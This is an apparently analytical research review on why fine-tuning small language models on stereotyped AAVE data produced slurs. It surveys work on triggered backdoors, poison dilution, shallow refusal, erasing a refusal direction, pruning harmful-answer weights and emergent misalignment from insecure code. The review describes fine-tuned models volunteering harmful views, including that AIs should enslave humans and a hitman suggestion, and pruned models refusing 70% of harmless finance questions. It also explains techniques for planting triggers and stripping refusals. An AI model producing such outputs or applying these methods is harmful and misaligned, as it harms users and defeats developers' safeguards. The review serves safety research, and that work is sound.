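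An older experiment on false facts is probably not relevant here. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, inserted false facts into a model's fine-tuning data and found that they leaked into unrelated answers. After training on a claim that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago, the model also gave 79 as the running speed of mammals. This leakage spreads words that were in the training data, so it can't account for slurs that were absent. It was also much weaker for facts that fitted common knowledge, and a familiar stereotype is unlikely to be new to a language model. At most, leakage might help to explain how stereotypes from the poisoned data reached answers to standard-English prompts.

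### Harm that depends on a trigger

If a model had memorised a link between dialect and contempt, the dialect would act as a trigger for the contempt. The clearest recent study of how far such links reach is Saxena's *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Earlier experiments had made misalignment appear only with a trigger by mixing a little harmful data that contained the trigger with a lot of ordinary data that didn't. Saxena asked whether a model trained without the ordinary data would still confine its bad behaviour to the trigger.

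The training data consisted of 1,247 examples of bad medical advice. Every prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between two tags, and every answer did so. Saxena fine-tuned three models on this data with LoRA, then asked them eight open questions unrelated to medicine, such as what the model would do as world leader. Each model gave 50 answers to each question, with and without the instruction about tags. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and answers below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned.

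| Model | Misaligned without the trigger | Misaligned with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Adding ordinary medical advice without the trigger to the training data barely changed the results, which were 0.2–0.5% without the trigger and 11.8–21.8% with it.

Verbatim memory can't produce this pattern, because a set of medical questions contains no answers about ruling the world. A general weakening of safety training can't produce it either, because that would show up whether or not the prompt mentioned tags. The models trained on one kind of harm and produced others, but almost only when the prompt resembled the training prompts in one arbitrary respect. Similarly, a model trained on polite stereotypes could learn to be abusive in general, including using slurs, but only in reply to AAVE.

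None of the experiment's eight questions was a harmful request, so it shows only that a trigger can confine the harm a model produces without being asked for it. It did not test whether a trigger also confines a loss of refusals. This limit matters because the slurs in the dialect study came from hostile prompts.

Saxena also reworded the trigger. One Qwen model gave 21.8% misaligned answers with the original instruction, 11.2% and 10.0% with two paraphrases, and less than 0.2% with no trigger. Another Qwen model, trained with an instruction to begin every answer with "it looks like a duck", gave 17.5% misaligned answers with that instruction. Versions about quacking or walking like a duck, or probably being one, gave between 15.0% and 23.8%. Saxena concludes that the models respond to the trigger's meaning rather than its wording.

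The evidence doesn't fully support that. Both paraphrases of the first trigger named the same two tags, and every version of the second contained the word "duck", so a model that had learned to respond to only a few tokens would also have passed. A trigger phrased without any of the original words would be a better test. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of a different backdoor, started from the hypothesis that the model would learn the general structure of its trigger, but found that it had learned something narrower. Saxena does establish that a trigger need not match exactly, so a dialect can serve as one even though no two AAVE prompts share all the same features.

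### A switch or a slope?

Dialect confined the toxicity less cleanly than Saxena's tags did. In the 1B Llama at 5% poison, much of the toxicity also appeared in standard English. Mistral's toxicity was almost entirely confined to AAVE with 200 poisoned examples in the larger dataset, but with 40 in the smaller one it scored nearly the same in both dialects, 10.78 in AAVE and 9.45 in standard English.

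We should expect some leakage. When Saxena repeated the experiment with risky financial advice, the models gave misaligned answers 6.25–16.25% of the time even without the trigger, compared with only 1.25–2.5% for advice on extreme sports. Saxena attributes the difference to money coming up in all kinds of general knowledge, which makes the harm harder to confine to the trigger. Stereotypes of Black people are surely at least as hard to confine, because the subject can come up in any dialect.

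But harmfulness may vary gradually with a prompt's similarity to the training data, rather than being controlled by a switch. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how close test prompts lay to the centre of the harmful training data in the original model's internal representations. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This would explain, without a separate rule about dialect, why AAVE prompts get the most toxic answers and standard-English versions of the same prompts get fewer. The AAVE prompts most resemble the poisoned prompts, and the standard-English versions are somewhat further away. Saxena's paraphrases, which worked about half as well as the original instruction, also fit this explanation.

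The mixed results in the dialect study fit a gradual rise in toxicity with the number of AAVE features in a prompt better than a sudden jump at some threshold. The two accounts make different predictions for prompts with only a few of these features, because only a gradual rise implies intermediate toxicity. On either account, the model learned the hostility from the poisoned data and did not just lose a restraint.

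### When diluting the poison makes it stronger

In the dialect study's oddest result, 200 poisoned examples sometimes did more harm when mixed with 15,000 ordinary examples than with 4,000. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that an effect like this can be real. They named it after homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

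Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't show it. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it still answered everyone in English. But when they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

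Extra training does not explain the change. Training on the same 5,000 lists alone, repeated for as many steps as the large mixture, produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4%. Three further experiments showed that the effect does not depend on subliminal learning either. In one, the model gave Michael obsolete nineteenth-century names for birds, which led it to adopt a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects. In another, it trained on answers that gamed their marking criteria, under a system prompt that asked for this. The third used a small image classifier, with a white patch in the corner of mislabelled digits.

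| Trait and trigger | Poison alone | Poison with matching clean data | Diluted model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German; "Michael" | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona; "Michael" | 10.0% at most | 71.9% | about 6% at most |
| Misaligned answers; system prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digit misread as 7; white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% | 0.3% at most |

Both datasets in the misalignment experiment had 970 examples, so the diluted one contained only a fifth as much poisoned data as the undiluted one, but it had more than twice the effect.

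Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poison, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the training data can't show which of them goes with the trait. Training favours the smallest change that fits, and because the task is a much larger feature of the prompt than a name, the trait becomes attached to the task. It then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean examples of the same task without the trait make that solution untenable, and the trait moves to the trigger. The fraction of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

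$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and *a* and *c* are constants for how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, and adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

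Some of the dialect study's results fit this explanation. Three of the four models became more toxic in AAVE when the 200 poisoned examples were mixed with more clean data, and all four became less toxic in standard English, as expected if clean data helps a model associate the hostility with the dialect. Clarke and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on risky financial advice alone made a model misaligned on every prompt. When a trigger and general instruction data were added, the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

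The problem is that Abbas and colleagues used Dolly as their clean data, and Dolly prompts had no effect when Clarke and colleagues tested them in the bird experiment. Qwen3-8B showed the persona in at most one answer in 200 in each of seven settings. Dolly's general questions are too different from requests to name a bird to provide a contrast. They may be closer to the poisoned prompts in the dialect study, and Alpaca, a similar collection of general instructions, did have some effect in the misalignment experiment (9.7%, against 6.7% for poison alone and 15.7% for matched data). So Dolly might have supplied a weak contrast, but that should have only a weak effect. With the illustrative constants and 200 poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 4,000 to 15,000 raises *L* by no more than about 60%, whatever the value of *q*. The rises in the 1B Llama and Qwen were far larger.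 The constants come from a different setting, so this is only a rough guide.

Dialect is also unlikely to need clean data to work as a trigger. A name is one word in a prompt, whereas AAVE can affect the grammar and spelling of the whole prompt, so a model would be less likely to ignore it in favour of the task. Similarly, Saxena's models may have needed no clean data because the instruction about tags governed the form of every answer. Abbas and colleagues also never trained a model on the poison alone, so they did not show that it was inert without Dolly, which is the distinctive part of the finding.

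That leaves the 3B Llama, whose AAVE score collapsed when the clean data increased. Clarke and colleagues found that too much clean data can weaken a poison again, once a training batch contains fewer than one poisoned example on average. But there is little reason to apply this to the 3B Llama and not to the 1B model, which had the same data, so chance remains the simpler explanation. Single runs vary widely even where dilution demonstrably works. In one German setting, where Alpaca replaced half of the clean lists, five runs that differed only by chance ended at 8%, 2%, 6%, 18% and 18%. With one run for each model and dataset, as in the dialect study, a real dilution effect and an accident would be hard to tell apart.

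## How fine-tuning weakens refusal, even on harmless data

The slurs in the dialect study appeared in answers to hostile prompts, which the clean models had refused. The most direct explanation is therefore that fine-tuning weakened refusal, which can happen without any poisoned data. Fine-tuning on Dolly alone can weaken a model's safeguards, and Dolly made up at least 95% of every poisoned training set in the study. Some of the damage that Abbas and colleagues attribute to the stereotyped examples may have come from the thousands of harmless ones.

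### The first few words of a reply

Chat models begin nearly all their refusals with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

Starting a reply with one of these openings makes even base models, which have had no safety alignment, much less likely to answer harmfully. The Llama-2 base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text in pretraining that people who apologise and say they cannot do something seldom go on to do it.

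Safety alignment could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more probable. To see why, split the probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* into two factors:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here *h*₁ is the first token of the answer and *h*₍>₁₎ is the rest. Shrinking the first factor is enough to make the whole answer improbable, even if the second stays as high as in the base model. Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model with its base model on harmful answers and found that the predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When they started the aligned Llama-2's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

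The usual training methods do little to prevent this. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model's own replies to harmful requests soon begin with a refusal almost every time, so training rarely penalises what the model would write after a different opening.

A slur usually comes some way into a reply. If alignment acts mainly on the opening, fine-tuning only has to make the model start answering. Slurs may then appear at roughly the base model's rate, even if fine-tuning hasn't made the model more likely to use one once it is answering.

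Fine-tuning also changes the opening of an answer most. Training has the largest effect on target words to which the model assigns a low probability, and when the target is a compliant answer to a harmful request, those are mostly the first few words. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test instructions before fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six.

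The answers in a harmless dataset rarely open with a refusal either, so they may shift the openings in the same direction. Qi and colleagues tested this by holding the openings nearly still during harmless fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the training signal for the token at position *t* by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{p_{\theta}(y_t)}\right)$$

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), *p*_aligned is the token's probability in the original model and *p*_θ its probability in the model being trained. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more probable than it was. The constant β controls how fast it falls. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, the signal is down to 2% of its original strength with β = 2, but still at 89% with β = 0.1.

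Normal fine-tuning on a dataset of dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the training limited changes to the first few tokens of each answer, the rate was 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise nearly as well. On a dataset of database queries, the rate was 15.4% with normal fine-tuning and 3.2% with the limit. This is good evidence that changes to the first few tokens cause most of the damage in Llama-2. Gemma hardly needed the limit, since none of the harmless datasets raised its rate above 2.9%.

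Newer training methods can make alignment deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) compared a standard method of training on preferences with a staged version, and found that the standard method suppressed unsafe responses only about a third as strongly between their 20th and 100th tokens. How much alignment a few changed openings can undo therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

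### A direction for refusal

Refusal also has a simple signature inside the model. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

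$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this difference at several layers and token positions and kept the one that controlled refusal best. They then erased it from the activations **x** as the model ran:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$$

where r̂ is **r** scaled to length one. This removes whatever part of **x** points along the refusal direction and leaves everything else. In 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding **r** had the opposite effect. A Gemma model asked about the health benefits of yoga declined because yoga could be dangerous.

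The researchers also built the same erasure into the weights, without using any examples of harmful answers. This makes a rank-one change to each weight matrix, which even the smallest LoRA adapter can represent. A small update can therefore remove most refusals while leaving the model otherwise capable.

But Arditi and colleagues removed the direction deliberately, and their experiments don't show that ordinary fine-tuning does the same. It could easily do so by accident, because nothing in the fine-tuning objective rewards the model for keeping the direction, and training on thousands of prompts that all get answers might weaken it. Measuring the direction before and after training on Dolly would show whether this happens.

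Later work has found more than one direction for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, although pushing a model along any of them had similar effects on how much it refused. *Minionese* (2026) reviews studies finding that several dimensions control refusal and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

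### The early evidence on harmless data

Qi and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and measured the share of harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the worst harmfulness rating. After training on the Dolly dataset, this share rose from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2 and from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5. After training on the Alpaca dataset, the shares were higher, at 16.1% and 31.8%.

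In their tests with Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more epochs did not necessarily. They suggested that the model might lose some of its earlier safety training, or that training it to be more helpful might make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Refusals weakened unevenly across topics, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the worst affected. Hate speech was not among them, so average figures for harmful requests may overstate how far fine-tuning on Dolly alone would have weakened refusals of racist prompts.

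A year later, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, studied hateful language directly. They fine-tuned six small chat models on Dolly with LoRA for one epoch, then gave them 2,400 prompts, many chosen to draw out toxic text. A classifier for abuse aimed at groups scored the output. The table shows the percentage of toxic responses for the four models with a public base version.

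| Model | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Toxicity rose in every model except Llama-2. On the 100 prompts about race, it rose in five of the six models, including Gemma-2-2B, where it went from 1% to 10%. These results suggest that fine-tuning on Dolly alone can make a chat model more racist, although this wasn't quite a direct test. Most of the output stayed non-toxic.

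Hawkins and colleagues proposed a way to tell forgetting from new learning. If a model had forgotten its safety training, its toxicity should return to its base model's rate. If the models had learned new behaviour from Dolly, they should all end up at a similar rate. The results fit the second prediction slightly better. Gemma-2B had the least toxic base model but ended up the most toxic, well above its base rate, while Llama-2 had the most toxic base model and ended up the least toxic. All six models started between 0.6% and 6.3% and finished between 5.8% and 8.8%. But the base rates are also fairly close together, and four models are too few to settle the question.

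### Later results vary widely

More recent studies have found anything from almost no effect to a large one. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca and tried three automated jailbreaks on it. The average success rate rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Fine-tuning on two openly harmful datasets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. General ability barely changed in any of these models, so the harmful data weakened the safeguards without damaging the model as a whole.

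In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models in the dialect study, on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. They scored its responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The model averaged 1.04 on a standard set of requests, and 1.68 and 1.50 on two others. If Dolly affects this model as little as Alpaca did, harmless data can't explain much of what Abbas and colleagues saw in it.

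Dolly itself had a much larger effect when Orgad, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on it for *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). They trained for one epoch, using LoRA with rank 128, a scaling factor (alpha) of 16 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They then made harmful requests, without a jailbreak, in five categories including hate speech. On StrongREJECT (a 0 to 1 scale), Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300, Qwen2.5-14B 0.204 and Qwen2.5-32B 0.224. Without fine-tuning, the same models had scored 0.026, 0.088 and 0.095 on untranslated English requests in a separate test of translated prompts. So Dolly more than doubled the Qwen models' scores and raised Llama's more than tenfold.

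These results don't contradict those for Alpaca, because the studies also differ in how they trained the models. Pandey and colleagues used the same Llama model with a learning rate ten times lower, and stopped training once the model fitted the data to a set level. Wang and colleagues used far fewer examples than Dolly contains. Qi's 2023 results don't suggest that Dolly is worse than Alpaca, so the settings and the amount of training probably matter more than the choice of dataset.

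The choice of control is therefore crucial in the dialect study, but Abbas and colleagues don't make clear whether their clean models were also trained on Dolly. Training larger models on Dolly alone seems to make them comply with unsafe requests occasionally, whereas Abbas and colleagues describe models that comply readily. Fine-tuning may weaken refusal more in very small models. After Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama on harmless data, it fulfilled about three-quarters of unsafe requests, though it may have fulfilled many of them before fine-tuning too.

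### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

The Dolly dataset wasn't written to teach hate speech or malware, so a model that produces them after training on it presumably learned to do so earlier. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that support this ability and tested how the model behaved without them.

They began by collecting harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model. For every weight *W* in the original model, they then calculated a score:

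$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})$$

The loss 𝓛 is high when the model gives the harmful answer a low probability. Its derivative with respect to a weight, the gradient, measures how a small change in that weight affects the loss. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −*I*. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, then *I* is their product, −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. The harmful answer becomes less probable, so the weight was helping to produce it. A positive *I* means the weight was making the harmful answer less probable.

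They averaged the scores over 412 harmful answers and selected the weights with the most negative averages. Many of these weights might also have been important for ordinary language, so they repeated the calculation on 412 harmless Alpaca examples, this time ignoring the sign, and spared any weight that ranked high there. They then pruned the remaining selected weights by setting them to zero.

The pruned weights made up only 0.0005–0.001% of the model, or about 40,000 to 80,000 of Llama's eight billion. Removing them greatly reduced harmful answers. In tests where the researchers supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 and that of the 14-billion-weight Qwen from 0.17 to zero. The models kept most of their general ability, and instruction-following declined most. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of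 similar size had essentially no effect.

The method worked less well in the hardest test, in which the researchers also disabled refusals. Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned 32-billion-weight Qwen still scored 0.46. The pruned weights are important for harmful answers, but these two models could still produce many without them.

When Orgad and colleagues used only requests for malware to choose which weights to prune, pruning also substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. They had removed any training examples that also belonged to the category being tested. But the weights behind harmful answers hardly overlapped with those for answering trivia questions. Producing hate speech therefore seems to rely partly on the same weights as complying with other harmful requests, which would help explain how a general loss of refusals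 could lead to slurs.

### Producing harm and recognising it

Pruning left the models largely able to recognise harm. The quality of Llama's explanations of why a request was harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama still identified almost every harmful request, but it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2% before pruning. The researchers had to supply the first words of these answers too, because the pruned models otherwise refused even to explain what was wrong with a request.

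Orgad and colleagues also pruned the weights behind refusals, which made the models produce more harmful answers. They describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that stay intact, and the location of the refusal weights supports this description. Pruning these weights in five to seven consecutive layers, 11–16% of the model, was as effective as pruning them everywhere, while no comparably small group of layers accounted for harmful answers.

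*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar in models that were generating harmful text. As a harmful response went on, its harmfulness became easier to detect from the model's activations, provided that the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model can therefore keep producing harmful text while representing it as harmful, so one that answers a hostile prompt with slurs hasn't necessarily lost the information that they are offensive.

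The separation also seems to depend on safety alignment. In the OLMo-3 series, pruning the instruction-tuned checkpoint reduced harmful answers by 38.5%. Pruning the checkpoint from the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, reduced them by 94.1%. Both tests disabled refusals and allowed the same loss of accuracy on trivia questions. Alignment may therefore do more than teach the model to refuse, although further training of any kind could have contributed.

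Two results limit how far this applies to the dialect study. The separation grew with model size, and Orgad and colleagues found none in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the size of Qwen that Abbas and colleagues used. They also found none in Mistral-7B-Instruct once they disabled refusals, and they attributed this to its lack of explicit safety training. The dialect study's other two models have one and three billion weights. So in most or all of the study's models, harmful answers may depend on the same weights as ordinary language.

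### Does fine-tuning release an existing ability?

To link this to harmless fine-tuning, Orgad and colleagues pruned each model, then trained it on Dolly exactly as before. The table compares the results with those for the unpruned models. The scores from before the Dolly training again come from the English requests in the translation test.

| Model | Intact, before Dolly | Intact, after Dolly | Pruned, before Dolly | Pruned, after Dolly |
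|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

For Llama, the result strongly suggests that fine-tuning released an ability the model already had. The researchers chose the weights before the model had trained on Dolly, and without those weights most of the damage from Dolly disappeared. If Dolly had taught the model to produce harmful answers, weights chosen beforehand probably would not matter so much.

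The evidence gets weaker as the models get larger. When the 32-billion-weight Qwen was fine-tuned on Dolly, its score rose by 0.140 if it had been pruned first and by 0.129 if it hadn't. Pruning lowered the score both before and after fine-tuning, but it didn't make the rise any smaller. Since Dolly wasn't meant to teach harmful answers, this model probably had other ways to produce them that the pruning missed.

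Pruning also makes models refuse more, which complicates the comparison. Pruned Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3% before pruning. A model that refuses this often may need more fine-tuning before it complies with harmful requests. Some of the protection against fine-tuning on Dolly could therefore come from the extra refusals rather than from a lost ability to produce harmful content. Tests with refusals disabled show that pruning does impair that ability, but the researchers didn't combine those tests with training on Dolly.

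Orgad and colleagues write that their method establishes "necessity but not sufficiency". Removing the weights reduces harmful answers, but the weights can't produce such answers alone. Keeping only those weights and zeroing the rest makes the model collapse, because writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, general knowledge and other abilities. The pruned weights are one component of the ability to write harmful answers, and finding them doesn't show what fine-tuning on Dolly changed.

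Another experiment suggests that pruning left most of the underlying knowledge in place. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to give harmful answers, although some of the answers had the right format but little useful content. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model about malware, fraud and violence from scratch. The same reasoning applies to slurs, which take far less knowledge to produce than working malware does.

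Harmless fine-tuning probably releases abilities the model already has. The main reason to think so is that the model must have learned the harmful content somewhere, and Dolly is an unlikely source. The pruning results support this for Llama but are weaker evidence of how the release happens. The poison in the dialect study may have worked differently, because demeaning answers could teach a model something that Dolly can't.

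### Why some harmless data does more damage

Wang and colleagues explain the uneven effects of harmless data by how training changes a model's behaviour, as well as by what the data contains. Suppose an aligned model refuses a harmless question because it sounds dangerous, and the training data supplies an ordinary, helpful answer. This harmless example trains the model to answer where it would have refused, and so does training on harmful requests and answers. The model may then also answer harmful requests that it has never trained on.

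They argue that this happens only if the model initially refuses many of the training questions and those questions have no superficial feature that lets the model stop refusing them without changing how it refuses in general.

They tested the conditions by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless datasets that differed in how many questions the model initially refused and whether it could rely on a superficial pattern that set those questions apart. In one dataset, the model initially refused 94% of the questions but had such a pattern to rely on, and after training it failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests. In another, it initially refused 91% of the questions and had no such pattern, and after training it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests. When there was no pattern but the model had initially refused only 33% of the questions, it failed to refuse 11% of harmful requests after training.

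A further experiment kept the answers the same and varied how often the model initially refused the questions. As the initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the average harmfulness of the trained model's answers to harmful requests rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. The original model scored 1.01. Each result comes from one training run, but the differences are large and in the expected order.

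Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove many refusals and still leave the answers much milder than harmful data would. After training on 1,000 of the most damaging harmless examples, a model used no refusal phrase in 94% of its answers to harmful requests, but the answers' average harmfulness was only 2.47 out of 5. Llama-3.2-3B scored 2.56 after training on such data, compared with 4.74 after training on openly harmful data.

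Wang and colleagues also looked for a shared change in the weights by comparing the updates from their data and from ordinary harmless data with the updates from two harmful datasets. Across all the weights they examined, the updates from their data were barely more similar to the harmful updates than those from ordinary data were (0.14 against 0.11 for one harmful dataset, and 0.30 against 0.29 for the other, where 1 means the same direction). The gap widened only when they kept the 5% of weights where the updates from their data and ordinary data differed most. This is weak support for a common mechanism, and their behavioural results are much more convincing.

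This theory doesn't fully explain why training on Dolly clearly weakened refusal in the models that Orgad and colleagues tested. An aligned model should refuse few of Dolly's ordinary questions, so training on them should replace few refusals. The shift in opening words may explain the rest of the effect. Training can change how a model begins its replies even on questions it wouldn't refuse, especially if the new answers start differently from its own.

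The theory may fit the poisoned data better. Abbas and colleagues don't report how the original models replied to the poisoned prompts, but a safety-trained model would probably refuse to give a stereotyped answer or would answer politely. Training on the poisoned data would then change its behaviour a lot. Every poisoned prompt was also in AAVE, an obvious superficial pattern, so a model could learn to drop its restraint only for prompts in AAVE.

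A model can therefore lose its refusals and learn to associate harmful output with a trigger at the same time. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2024 by fine-tuning Llama-2 on 200 examples. Half paired harmful requests containing a trigger with harmful answers, and the rest paired harmful requests without the trigger with refusals. The model then gave harmful answers to 90.9% of test requests with the trigger and 7.6% without it. But that training set explicitly taught the model to keep refusing when the trigger was absent. In the dialect study, the data without the trigger was Dolly, which does nothing to reinforce refusals and may weaken them. If the models did learn from the poisoned data to stop refusing in AAVE, some of that change would probably have spread to standard English.

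## How narrow harmful data teaches broader harmful behaviour

A model that has lost its refusals still produces abuse only when someone asks for it. The poisoned models in the dialect study may instead have learned a harmful disposition from a few hundred stereotyped answers, so that they would produce hostile content even when nobody asked for it. This is plausible because researchers have produced broader and stranger changes with training data that contained no hateful language.

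### Training on insecure code

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in a February 2025 preprint. *Nature* published their fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in January 2026.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises. In each one, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. In one example, the code copies a file as requested, then gives everyone on the computer permission to change it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new exercises.

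The fine-tuning data contained only code. The team then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions that were unrelated to programming and didn't ask for anything harmful. GPT-4o scored the answers with the same alignment and coherence thresholds that Saxena later used. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. When asked for its thoughts on AI, the fine-tuned model wrote that AIs should enslave humans. It suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband, and some of its answers praised Nazi ideology.

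The rate was about 50% in GPT-4.1, a more capable model, and very low in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning on harmful data other than code can also cause misalignment. The article's *Peer Review File* cites tests by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on the medical advice, 40% after the legal advice and 51% after the security advice. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the corresponding rates were 18%, 5% and 14%.

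These rates depend heavily on the questions. One of the journal's referees pointed out that misalignment was lower on a further 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, at around 3% or less in every model except GPT-4o. The team replied that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on those questions, and that they wanted to show that the effect exists, not to measure it exactly. The difference between zero and 20% is enough to show that it exists.

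### A model that complies but doesn't volunteer

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model to find out what caused the change. They fine-tuned the first on similar exercises with secure code, and it showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code alone does not cause it.

For the second, they kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code, for example to teach a class. This removed nearly all the misalignment. The answers in the two datasets were identical, so their vocabulary can't explain the difference. The code also had little vocabulary that could explain it. The researchers had searched the code for words connected with security, and the dataset contains no "kill" or "exploit".

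The third control matters most for the dialect study. To find out whether they had simply jailbroken their model, Betley and colleagues made a jailbroken one using other researchers' published fine-tuning attack. According to the blog post *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, 98% of the jailbroken model's training answers were harmless and 2% complied with a harmful request.

The jailbroken model complied with harmful requests, as intended, but gave almost no misaligned answers to the innocent questions. The insecure-code model expressed harmful views unprompted in a fifth of its answers to those questions, yet Evans, a co-author of the article, told researchers in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that it "mostly refuses harmful requests". The insecure-code model was also more clearly misaligned than the jailbroken model on tests of truthfulness and of unethical choices in text-based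 games.

This double difference is much more informative than either half alone. Suppose that fine-tuning could only weaken a single general restraint. Let *C* be the probability that a model complies with a harmful request, and *V* the probability that it volunteers harm in answer to an innocent question. Both should rise as the restraint weakens, so a model with a higher *C* should have a *V* at least as high. But the results were

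$$C_{\text{jailbroken}} > C_{\text{insecure}} \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{jailbroken}} < V_{\text{insecure}}$$

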